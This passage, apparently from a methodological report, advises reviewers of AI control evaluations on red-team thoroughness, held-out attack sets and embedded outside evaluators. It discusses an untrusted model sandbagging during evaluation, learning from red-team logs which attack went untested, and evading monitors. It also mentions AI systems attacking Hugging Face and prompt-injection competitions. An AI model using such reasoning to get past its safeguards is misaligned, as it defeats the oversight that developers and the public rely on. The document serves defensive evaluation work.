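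Briand and colleagues tried multiplying the estimate by a constant to cancel the usual error. For two inspectors, this made the variance of the estimates two to four times as large. It also worsened estimates that were already about right.

Four independent red teams are more than most developers will pay for, but comparing two can still be useful if the reviewer treats the resulting estimate as a minimum. Most errors are underestimates, so an estimate that many flaws remain is a good reason for another round of attacks, but testing shouldn't stop just because the estimate is near zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If a team has found 20 of 30 defects and the rule is to stop once 57% have been found, an estimate of 24 total defects is too low, but stopping is still correct. In their simulations, using Chapman's estimate to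 decide whether to inspect again led to better decisions than never inspecting again.

A check that takes much less work is to ask the red team members how many flaws they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated how thorough their own inspections had been, and the typical error was zero. They add that relying on such estimates alone makes the decision less transparent. Red team members who work for the developer may also feel pressure to give a low number, so the reviewer should ask each of them separately and in confidence.

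### When new discoveries dry up

Developers may also argue that the red team has stopped finding anything new. Research on fuzzing offers a way to quantify this argument. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species, with each path through the program counted as a species. The chance that the next input finds something new is at least as high as the chance that it finds a new weakness, so an estimate of the first is an upper limit on the second.

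The standard estimate of this chance, known as Good-Turing, is

chance of something new = things seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

A search that keeps finding new things probably has many more to find. If a red team makes 400 attempts and exactly two of the flaws it finds turn up only once, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new flaw is about 2 in 400, or 0.5%.

In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) measured how far off such estimates are. In four programs with known bugs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of hitting a new bug was on average about 120 to 3,600 times too high. Their improved estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high. Estimates that are too high can waste time on extra testing, but they don't make a program look safer than it is.

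Estimates of the chance of a new discovery can instead be too low when the testing tool adapts as it runs, for example by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them. For this kind of tool, one existing method's estimates were at least 100 times too low in every program that Lee and Böhme tested, and more than 1,000 times too low on average. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the underlying problem "adaptive bias". The chance of finding a given error rises over time, so past results are a poor guide to later ones.

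A red team learns much more between attempts than a fuzzer does. One new idea about how the monitor works can lead to five finds in a week after a month with none. A reviewer should therefore reject any precise figure that a developer derives from a period without finds.

### One severe miss

A control evaluation depends on the worst flaw in the safeguards, but counting flaws treats them all as equal. Suppose the safeguards have 15 flaws. Fourteen each give an attack a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the last gives it a 20% chance. A red team that finds only the first 14 has found 93% of the flaws but missed the worst one. Whether the evaluation is conservative depends on the model's best attack, so this team has done almost nothing to show that it is.

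Severe flaws may well be the ones a team misses. Developers check the obvious dangers first, so a severe flaw that survives until the evaluation is probably subtle. The reviewer should plant flaws that allow the full harm and report q1 for them separately. There will be few of these, so the estimate will be very uncertain. A team that finds three out of three could still have a true rate as low as 0.29.

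When comparing two teams, the reviewer should likewise ask how many of the severe flaws both teams found. If each team found one severe flaw and the two flaws were different, then each team missed a severe flaw that the other found, and that matters much more than the total of 19.

### Which attack would the model choose?

How much a missed attack matters also depends on how likely the model is to use it. Suppose N attacks would work equally well, and the red team finds all but one. The developer blocks those it knows about. If the remaining attack succeeds with probability s, then

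risk = s × the chance that the model chooses the missed attack

A model that picks an attack at random has a 1/N chance of choosing the one the red team missed. With 20 attacks and an s of 80%, the risk is 4%, which is under the 5% limit in the earlier example. A model that knows which attacks the red team tested will choose the missed one every time, which raises the risk to 80% even though the red team's work was equally good.

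Kaur points out that if the attacks in any test come from a different distribution than those in deployment, a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm in deployment unless something links the two distributions. Random choice is one such link, and a developer that relies on it should have to defend it.

The 4% figure depends on what happens after a blocked attack, even for a model that picks at random. If the safeguards raise the alarm and the developer shuts the model down, the model gets one try. If nobody notices the blocked attack, the model can work through the list and reach the missed attack within 20 tries. Running many copies at once also raises the risk. If 50 copies each pick an attack at random before anyone reacts, the chance that at least one picks the missed attack is 92%.

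A real model would probably be somewhere between random and fully informed, and how closely it resembles the red team matters. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) argues that an estimate of the remaining risk holds only for weaknesses that the testing tool could have reached, and for attackers with similarly powerful tools. Its example is a phone app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. If the tool can't simulate a low battery, no amount of testing with it provides evidence about that flaw.

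A developer can fairly argue for using the untrusted model to think up attacks. If the model doesn't come up with an idea in the evaluation, it may not come up with it in deployment either, so the attacks that the red team misses would tend to be ones the model wouldn't try. But if the model withheld its best ideas during the evaluation, the missed attacks are the ones it would use. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the evidence that the model wasn't holding back.

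A model could learn what the red team tested from a published report in its training data or from logs on a company network where it works. It could also infer this from the safeguards, since each repair is evidence of the attack that prompted it. The reviewer should ask where the developer keeps the red team's records, which models can read them, and whether the developer filters them out of training data. If the developer can't answer, the reviewer should assume that the model would choose the missed attack, and use the 80% figure.

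## Testing with attacks the developer has not seen

A held-out attack set contains attacks that an outside body keeps secret from the developer until the safeguards are final. Developers usually repair their safeguards whenever the red team gets through, so a low success rate at the end of an evaluation may mean only that the repairs stop the red team's attacks. The held-out attacks test whether the safeguards also stop attacks they were not repaired against.

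Held-out attacks, which the developer has not seen, also test the red team. They can reveal flaws in the real safeguards that the team missed, whereas a planted weakness shows how often the team finds a flaw that somebody else chose. If outsiders using attacks that the model could carry out get past the safeguards much more often than the red team did, the developer's estimate of the risk is too low.

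### Writing and keeping the attacks

In a control evaluation, an attack can consist of a written plan and the task in which the untrusted model carries it out. The people who write these attacks should have no contact with the red team and should know as much about the safeguards as the model could find out. The model also needs at least as much elicitation as the red team used.

A secret attack can still be of a kind the developer has prepared for. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 12 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They don't publish the prompts, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to them, but every jailbreak belongs to a known class, so a developer could have prepared for all the classes without seeing any of the prompts. Whoever keeps a set of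 held-out attacks should therefore read the red team's attack log in confidence and drop any class the team has already tried.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep sets of unseen attacks under controlled access. Controlled access protects the test and also the reviewer's privacy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an outside evaluation if the evaluators have too little privacy from the developer.

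Readers can't judge a test that is kept entirely secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a test's content private and making its design public. For a held-out attack set, the reviewer could publish the harm, the scoring rule, the number of attack families and the attack writers' qualifications, but not the attacks or the names of the families.

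A leak could affect the models as well as the developer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some models can reproduce complete questions and answers from public tests, even before developers fine-tune them. If held-out attacks reached the internet, a monitor might recognise them from its training, and the untrusted model might recognise the test.

### Splitting by family

Dividing a pool of attacks at random, one attack at a time, makes the test too easy. If twenty attacks exploit the same weakness, some will end up in each half of the pool, and safeguards tuned on those in one half will probably stop those in the other.

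Researchers who study attack detectors therefore hold out whole families of attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of models that screen web traffic, excludes one family from the training data and from every decision about thresholds in each round of testing. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) leaves out three types of attack, then puts back 5%, 10% or 25% of the examples from two of them to measure the effect of limited exposure. A reviewer could use this design to measure how much a small leak of the held-out attacks would matter.

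A developer that tests with only one family of attacks can badly misjudge a defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences with two families of automated jailbreaks. One defence let through 3% of attempts from the first family and about 19% from the second, even though the second family used far fewer tries per target. Another defence let through 75% from the first and 7% from the second.

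Evaluators can sometimes separate seen from unseen attacks by date. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), researchers settled the prompts for their defence, then added four attacks from other people's work six and a half weeks later. All four used images, but most of the earlier attacks used text. When the researchers compared image attacks only with each other, they found that the type of attack mattered, not whether it was new.

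Held-out attacks may also succeed more often simply because better attackers wrote them. To measure the effect of tuning alone, the reviewer can have the same people write every family of attacks and then choose at random which families the developer receives. The reviewer doesn't need this precaution to judge the red team, because if outsiders wrote better attacks that the model can carry out, the red team should have found them.

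### Running the test

The developer should freeze the safeguards before anyone runs a held-out attack, and give the keeper a digital fingerprint of the code, the monitor's instructions and the alarm thresholds. Human reviewers are part of the safeguards, so nobody should warn them that the test is coming. The outside reviewer should write down the scoring rule and the result that will count as a failure.

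The attacks should be mixed with ordinary, harmless tasks, because a monitor that flagged everything would stop every attack but be unusable in a real deployment. In a result that may be related, Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly, possibly because these models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A monitor could likewise learn what test attacks look like, so the reviewer should report the monitor's false alarms as well as the attacks it missed.

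The same person or model should score both sets without knowing which set an attack came from. Maple and colleagues had to leave one of their 12 jailbreaks out of the results because of a limitation in the scoring, and they found that AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Scoring errors largely cancel out in a comparison if they affect both sets equally, but they won't if the developer adjusted the scoring to suit its own attacks.

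### How large a gap is real?

Suppose attacks succeed in 4 of 200 of the developer's own cases (2%) and in 24 of 200 held-out cases (12%). The gap is 10 percentage points. For two separate sets of cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the uncertainty in each rate:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The standard error is 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points.

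This calculation treats the attacks as 200 unrelated ideas. If they come in 10 families of 20, safeguards that stop one attack will often stop the rest of its family, so each further attack from that family adds less information. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attacks in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if each family succeeds or fails as a whole. With 20 attacks in each family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so each set of 200 attacks counts as about 69 independent ones. The interval is then wider and now runs from about 2 to 18 points.

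| How the 200 attacks in each set are related | Each set counts as | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 200 | 5 to 15 points |
| 40 families of 5, correlation 0.1 | 143 | 4 to 16 points |
| 10 families of 20, correlation 0.1 | 69 | 2 to 18 points |
| 10 families of 20, correlation 0.3 | 30 | −3 to 23 points |

Writing more variations on the same ideas barely helps. Ten families of 200 attacks each would contain ten times as many attacks but count as only 96 independent ones. Writing new families is a better use of time.

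The conclusion depends on the assumed correlation of 0.1. If the correlation were above about 0.17, the interval would include zero, and the gap could be due to chance. Miller shows how to estimate the effect of clustering from the results. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. Ten families are too few for a precise estimate, so the reviewer should show the interval for several correlations.

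An average can also hide one family of attacks that succeeds far more often than the rest. If 18 of the 24 successes came from one family, attacks in that family would succeed 90% of the time, and a capable model would choose them. The reviewer should therefore also compare the best held-out family with the red team's best attack. If the held-out family is only slightly ahead, the reviewer should test it again with fresh examples, because the best of ten families is probably ahead partly by luck.

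### How reuse wears out a set

A developer that fails the test will want to repair its safeguards and try again. If the retest uses the same attacks, its result will be less reliable than the first, because the developer has learned something about them. This can happen even if the developer sees only its score.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to demonstrate the problem. They built a program to predict labels that were coin flips, so no program could be right more than half the time. They used the held-out data to help choose 500 variables from 10,000, then tested the program on the same data. It appeared to be right over 63% of the time.

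*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant with no skill can deliberately inflate their score in a prediction contest by submitting random guesses, keeping the ones that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The false improvement grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. For the same number of submissions, it would therefore be about ten times as large on a set of 200 items as on a set of 20,000. A developer could inflate its score by accident in a similar way if it made many small changes to its safeguards and kept whichever ones improved the score.

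One remedy is to give the developer less feedback. Blum and Hardt release a new score only when it is significantly better than the contestant's previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and report only whether a submission beat the previous best. This lets them calculate how far the measured result could be from the truth. With 5,000 test items, up to 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

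A held-out attack set is usually much smaller. With 200 attacks, the same formula gives margins of about 12 and 23 points, even if every attack is independent. Those margins are too wide to be useful for safeguards that let through 12% of attacks. Limiting feedback makes the set lose reliability more slowly, but a small set still can't be safely reused many times.

The mathematics describes the worst case, and results in practice have been better. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes studies in which heavily reused tests ranked models in much the same order as new data did. But a control evaluation depends on the actual rate of successful attacks, and a test can rank systems correctly while getting their scores wrong. Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting when AI agents searched for better models in the ordinary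 way. When they gave agents access to the individual test items and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score was over 10% too good at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A developer that sees which attacks got through and patches each one is closer to the second situation.

The reviewer should release only the overall result at first. If an attack reveals a serious flaw, the developer needs to know how it worked, since leaving the flaw in real safeguards is worse than losing a test. The reviewer should then retire the whole family of similar attacks, because a repair that stops one may also stop the others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one for practice after its round. A reviewer with 40 attack families could run four rounds of ten families each.

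The reviewer should also keep a record of every run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how a company can inflate its ranking by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of its safeguards that would each let through 12% of attacks in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best of the ten will appear to let through only about 8.5% on average.

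### How evaluators keep their tests private

The research consortium MLCommons combines these precautions in *AILuminate* (2025), a test of whether models give hazardous answers. MLCommons paid suppliers to write new prompts for the test. Developers can request 12,000 practice prompts, while another 12,000 are kept confidential for the official score. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve and can rotate them into the official set to look for signs of overfitting.

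The American standards agency NIST often keeps the data for its face recognition tests secret even after a test is over. Secrecy is harder when a developer runs the system under test because, as Truong and colleagues point out, every API call to an AI model sends the developer the full test item. The ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, deals with this by using separate sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the organisers have sent to commercial models and regard as partly exposed, and another 120 that they keep fully private for the final scores. An earlier version of the contest was less careful, using the same 100 hidden puzzles from 2020 to 2024 and giving out about 10,000 scores based on them (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

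In a control evaluation, it is hard to keep attacks secret from the developer because the safeguards normally run on the developer's computers. With on-site access, a reviewer may be able to run the attacks on a sealed copy of the safeguards. Otherwise, the reviewer should assume that the developer has seen each attack once it has been run.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gets many of its attacks from the public. It has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which people tried to mislead AI agents with instructions hidden in material that the agents read. The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

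The organisers removed only exact copies, so the total of 8,648 counts an attack with one changed word as new, as well as the same attack on a different model. Participants averaged about 19 successes each, and many were probably variations on one idea. Anyone who builds a held-out set from a competition needs to sort the attacks into families first. Most of these attacks also come from people who want to misuse a model or hijack an agent, so they may not suit a control evaluation, where the model itself is the attacker.

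Gray Swan also sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it tests. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings they can cite when they release a model, and a steady supply of attacks for training models and designing safeguards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan built one of its competitions in partnership with major developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Truong and colleagues warn that an evaluator with paying clients may shape a test in the clients' favour. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and hides the models' names from participants, which helps guard against this. A reviewer who uses Gray Swan's attacks should still ask whether the developer has already bought or received attacks from the same competitions, since those attacks would no longer be held out.

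### Old attacks and adaptive attackers

The main objection to a held-out set is that its attacks are fixed before the test, and perhaps written for other safeguards, whereas a capable attacker studies the defence it faces and adapts. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competition, Zou (2025) reported that adaptive attackers eventually broke every agent they faced, and argued that fixed tests create a false sense of security.

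The reviewer can partly answer this objection by having outside attackers study the safeguards closely and write attacks tailored to them. The attackers still can't react to what happens during the test. If the reviewer lets them try, fail and try again, they become a second red team. This is a stronger test, but the attackers need much more time and access. A fixed set of attacks takes less work to run and can show whether the stronger test is urgently needed.

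If a fixed plan that the developer has not seen gets through more often than the red team's best attack, that is strong evidence that the red team missed a better attack. An attacker who could adapt would do at least as well as the fixed plan. The developer could object that the difference was chance, that the scoring was wrong or that the deployed model couldn't carry out the plan, but the reviewer can check each of these. If none of them explains the result, the red team was too weak to support the developer's claim.

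A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, even when the score is nearly perfect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four families of attack, leaving each one out of training in turn. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks from the omitted family. But if each family counts as one trial, a detector that passes all four could still fail against up to 60% of families. That figure assumes the four families are a random sample of all possible ones, and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

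The safeguards may also pass because the held-out attacks were poor. A reviewer can check for this by running the same attacks on an older version of the safeguards with known flaws. If the attacks fail there too, the pass is almost no evidence about the current version. If they succeed, the current safeguards are better than the old ones, but there could still be an attack that neither the red team nor the people who wrote the held-out set thought of.

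## Bringing in outside attackers

An attacker who can adapt after a failed attempt is harder to stop than any set of attacks written in advance. Outsiders can fill that role, and their results also help a reviewer judge the developer's own red team. As with held-out attacks, a failure to get past the safeguards is much weaker evidence than a success, because the outsiders may have had too little time or access. The terms they work under therefore matter almost as much as their skill.

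### What the developer's own team does better

In-house attackers know how the company's systems fit together and can ask the engineers who built them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety work but don't replace it. It has an obvious interest in that view, but Apollo Research, which evaluates models from outside, also accepts that developers know more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn.

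An in-house team can also work all year. If a developer changes its safeguards every two weeks, outsiders who visit twice a year will test two of about 26 versions.

Keeping the work inside the company also means that fewer people have access to its secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, each outside organization with a copy of an attack log is another place it could leak from.

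In-house attackers are more likely than outsiders to share the developer's assumptions about what a hostile model would do, and they work for a company that would like its safeguards to pass. Apollo Research adds that understanding scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can use those skills at several developers. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that no single team could explore every useful idea for an evaluation, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The best arrangement is probably a permanent in-house team that outsiders challenge regularly.

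Outsiders can supply attacks in four main ways:

| | Access they need | Main cost | Main secrecy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent in for the developer to run | A description of the safeguards | A few weeks of experts' time | The developer sees every attack |
| A team inside the company | Systems, documents and staff | Months of skilled work, plus the hosts' time | Outsiders see confidential systems |
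| A government institute | The model and its safeguards before use | Public money and scarce specialists | The institute may be unable to publish |
| A competition or bounty | An API to a copy of the safeguards | Prizes, and building the copy | Many strangers study the safeguards |

### Sending attacks in

Letting outsiders submit attacks requires the least from a developer, because its own staff run the attacks and the outsiders never get access to the model. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it estimated the worst-case abilities of gpt-oss. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat the training involved, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its methods instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several weeks of exchanges in which OpenAI shared transcripts and training details and collected recommendations. OpenAI changed its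 final procedure as a result, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

The weakness is that the people who run the attacks may prefer them to fail. An attack often needs several small repairs before it works, and an engineer at the company can give up after the first error. The reviewer can reduce this risk by agreeing on a minimum number of attempts, letting the attack's author read the transcripts and revise the plan, and watching a random sample of the runs.

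The proposals can also show how widely the red team searched, even before anyone runs them. The reviewer takes a sealed copy of the attack log, so that nobody can add to it later, then checks each proposal against it. If outsiders send 30 ideas and 24 are already in the log, the team had thought of four-fifths of them. The other six are the ones to run first.

### Working inside the company

Outsiders who work on the premises can build attacks, run them and adapt. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Severe risks can arise while the company uses the model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The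 point about procedures matters most for a control evaluation, because the red team attacks those procedures.

In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. A three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. Exercises of that size are cheap for companies that spend billions on computing. Longer visits cost much more. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work, and OpenAI's staff will have to spend time answering their questions.

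The usual worry about letting outsiders in is that secrets will leak. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that working on site can make deep access safer, because the developer can provide it under stronger security controls. They recommend that developers start now with at least three subjects: monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. The first two cover much of what a control evaluation tests. They also want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

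A reviewer who wants to assess the developer's red team as well as its safeguards should withhold the team's attack log from the outsiders at first. The outsiders should still get everything that the model could find out about the safeguards. After a fixed period, they can read the log and build on it. Suppose the in-house team's best attack succeeds 3% of the time, and the outsiders reach 9% before seeing the log and 14% after combining its ideas with their own. The developer should use 14% as the measured rate, provided the model could carry out the attack. The rise from 3% to 9% is evidence about the in-house team's strength. If the outsiders had read the log on the first day, they might also have reached 14%, but it would have been impossible to tell how much of the improvement was theirs.

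The period without the log also keeps the two lists of flaws independent enough to compare. Outsiders who spend a year beside the company's researchers will pick up their assumptions, which makes the lists less independent, so the reviewer should replace some of the outsiders between visits.

### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and it may have knowledge that no company has. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers can lack the data or expertise. A security service's experience of sabotage by insiders could be useful in a control evaluation.

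OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. The institutes tested the systems' abilities and their safeguards against biological misuse, so this work is only indirect evidence of how well the institutes would attack control measures.

In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute suggests that companies guarantee not to log its tests. That guarantee is hard to give in a control evaluation, because a monitor needs a record of what the model does. A compromise is to store the records where the people who build the safeguards can't read them until the test is over.

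UK AISI also suggests testing whenever the risk may have changed, such as when a model beats the previous best, when a company adds tools or lets users fine-tune, or when outside researchers find new ways to use a model. Each of these events could make the simulated attacker stronger, so a developer could use the same list to decide when to bring its attackers back.

An institute that works with several developers can compare their red teams, which no single developer can do. The public may never see the comparison, though. If the institute depends on the developers' goodwill for access, it also has a reason to soften its criticism.

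### Competitions and bounties

Open competitions bring in far more people than a developer could employ. They are also fairly cheap, since Gray Swan's prizes have averaged roughly $53,000 per competition.

Outside attackers need a realistic target, but providing one could reveal the safeguards to the public, and so perhaps to the untrusted model. A developer could instead give them a copy of the safeguards with the same design but different details. The results would apply only to the design, so someone would still have to try the best attacks on the real safeguards. The attackers would also have to direct the untrusted model rather than try to get past the monitor themselves.

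A bounty pays anyone who reports a flaw. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety if few skilled people tried to claim it, though developers may be tempted to cite it anyway. Suppose the reward is $20,000 and a skilled attacker expects to spend 200 hours for a 5% chance of success. The expected pay is $1,000, or $5 an hour, so few skilled people will try. Expected pay of $100 an hour would require a reward of $400,000. A reviewer should ask how many people worked on the bounty and for how long, and disregard the bounty as evidence if the developer doesn't know.

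Competitions are good for finding kinds of attack that nobody had listed, but they are a poor way to measure attack success rates because entrants put in very different amounts of effort. They also offer an unusually direct test of the developer's own red team, which can enter under a false name. The team should have an advantage because it knows the real safeguards, so finishing in the middle of the rankings would suggest that it is weak.

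### The agreements of 2026

The terms on which AI companies admit outsiders changed quickly in 2026. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. They also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit refusals to those grounds.

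METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

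The pilot also let any company leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the disclosure of its information. METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Silent exits would distort the public record if companies used them to avoid bad results. For example, if ten developers began such a review and two of the three heading for damaging findings left, readers would see one damaging report out of eight instead of three out of ten.

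METR admits that wanting to keep good relations with the companies influenced its judgment. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators are this frank about such pressures. But a reviewer judging one company's red team can't hold back in the same way, because an unflattering claim may be the main finding.

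In September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for these conditions at least:

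- Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies can't retaliate over unflattering findings, through lawsuits or by cutting off funds.
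- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Four days later, OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one priority is to check the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the stated conditions. Another priority, which comes close to a control evaluation, is to test the safeguards, including how agents interact with access controls and isolated test environments under realistic conditions.

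The same document gives developers time before publication to fix what assessors find. That is sensible when assessors find a working attack, but the report should then give the success rate both before and after the fix. Otherwise readers will learn nothing about the red team that missed the flaw.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

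| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
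| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no payment |

None of these is mainly a check on OpenAI's red team. The closest is another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed to it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research will examine the claim, among others, that strong evaluations and red teaming don't bring out subversion, which could lead it to ask how strong the red teaming was. Until one of these groups reports on the red team's strength, a developer shouldn't cite having outsiders in its offices as evidence that its red team is good.

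The access also falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access won't be comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

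By December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could keep Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

Restrictions on conversations with staff are particularly damaging to a review of a red team. The engineers who maintain a monitor usually know which parts of it worry them, but attack logs don't record those worries, and engineers are unlikely to volunteer them if their employer has to be part of the conversation.

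Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that such visits could also achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach, too, will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic has pledged employee-level access, which would resolve many of the complaints about OpenAI's pilots. It would not settle who controls what the evaluators publish or whether the company has to act on their findings.

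### Who controls the report

The recent agreements give evaluators more control over their reports than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did, though companies can still remove a lot.

| Terms | Who decides on publication | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | OpenAI approves in writing | Anything it doesn't approve |
| METR's pilot | METR | Any non-public information about the company |
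| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The evaluator | Specified sensitive information, for a limited time |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious obstacle in a control evaluation. A developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and that is the model its internal safeguards most need to contain. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them. Outside readers will have to judge OpenAI by the results for its released models.

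Apollo Research negotiated a rule that lets it publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disclosing these refusals doesn't make up for missing evidence, but it prevents a company from restricting an assessment and then presenting it as a full one.

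Developers can reasonably keep working attacks secret, but they have a poor case for hiding how often those attacks worked. Before the work starts, the outsiders and the developer should agree on a short list of facts that the developer can't redact. The list should include the highest success rate, the version of the safeguards tested, the hours spent, any access the developer refused, and whether the in-house team had already found the most successful attack.

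### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Publishing a flaw makes a deployment safer only if the developer fixes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 indicated a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

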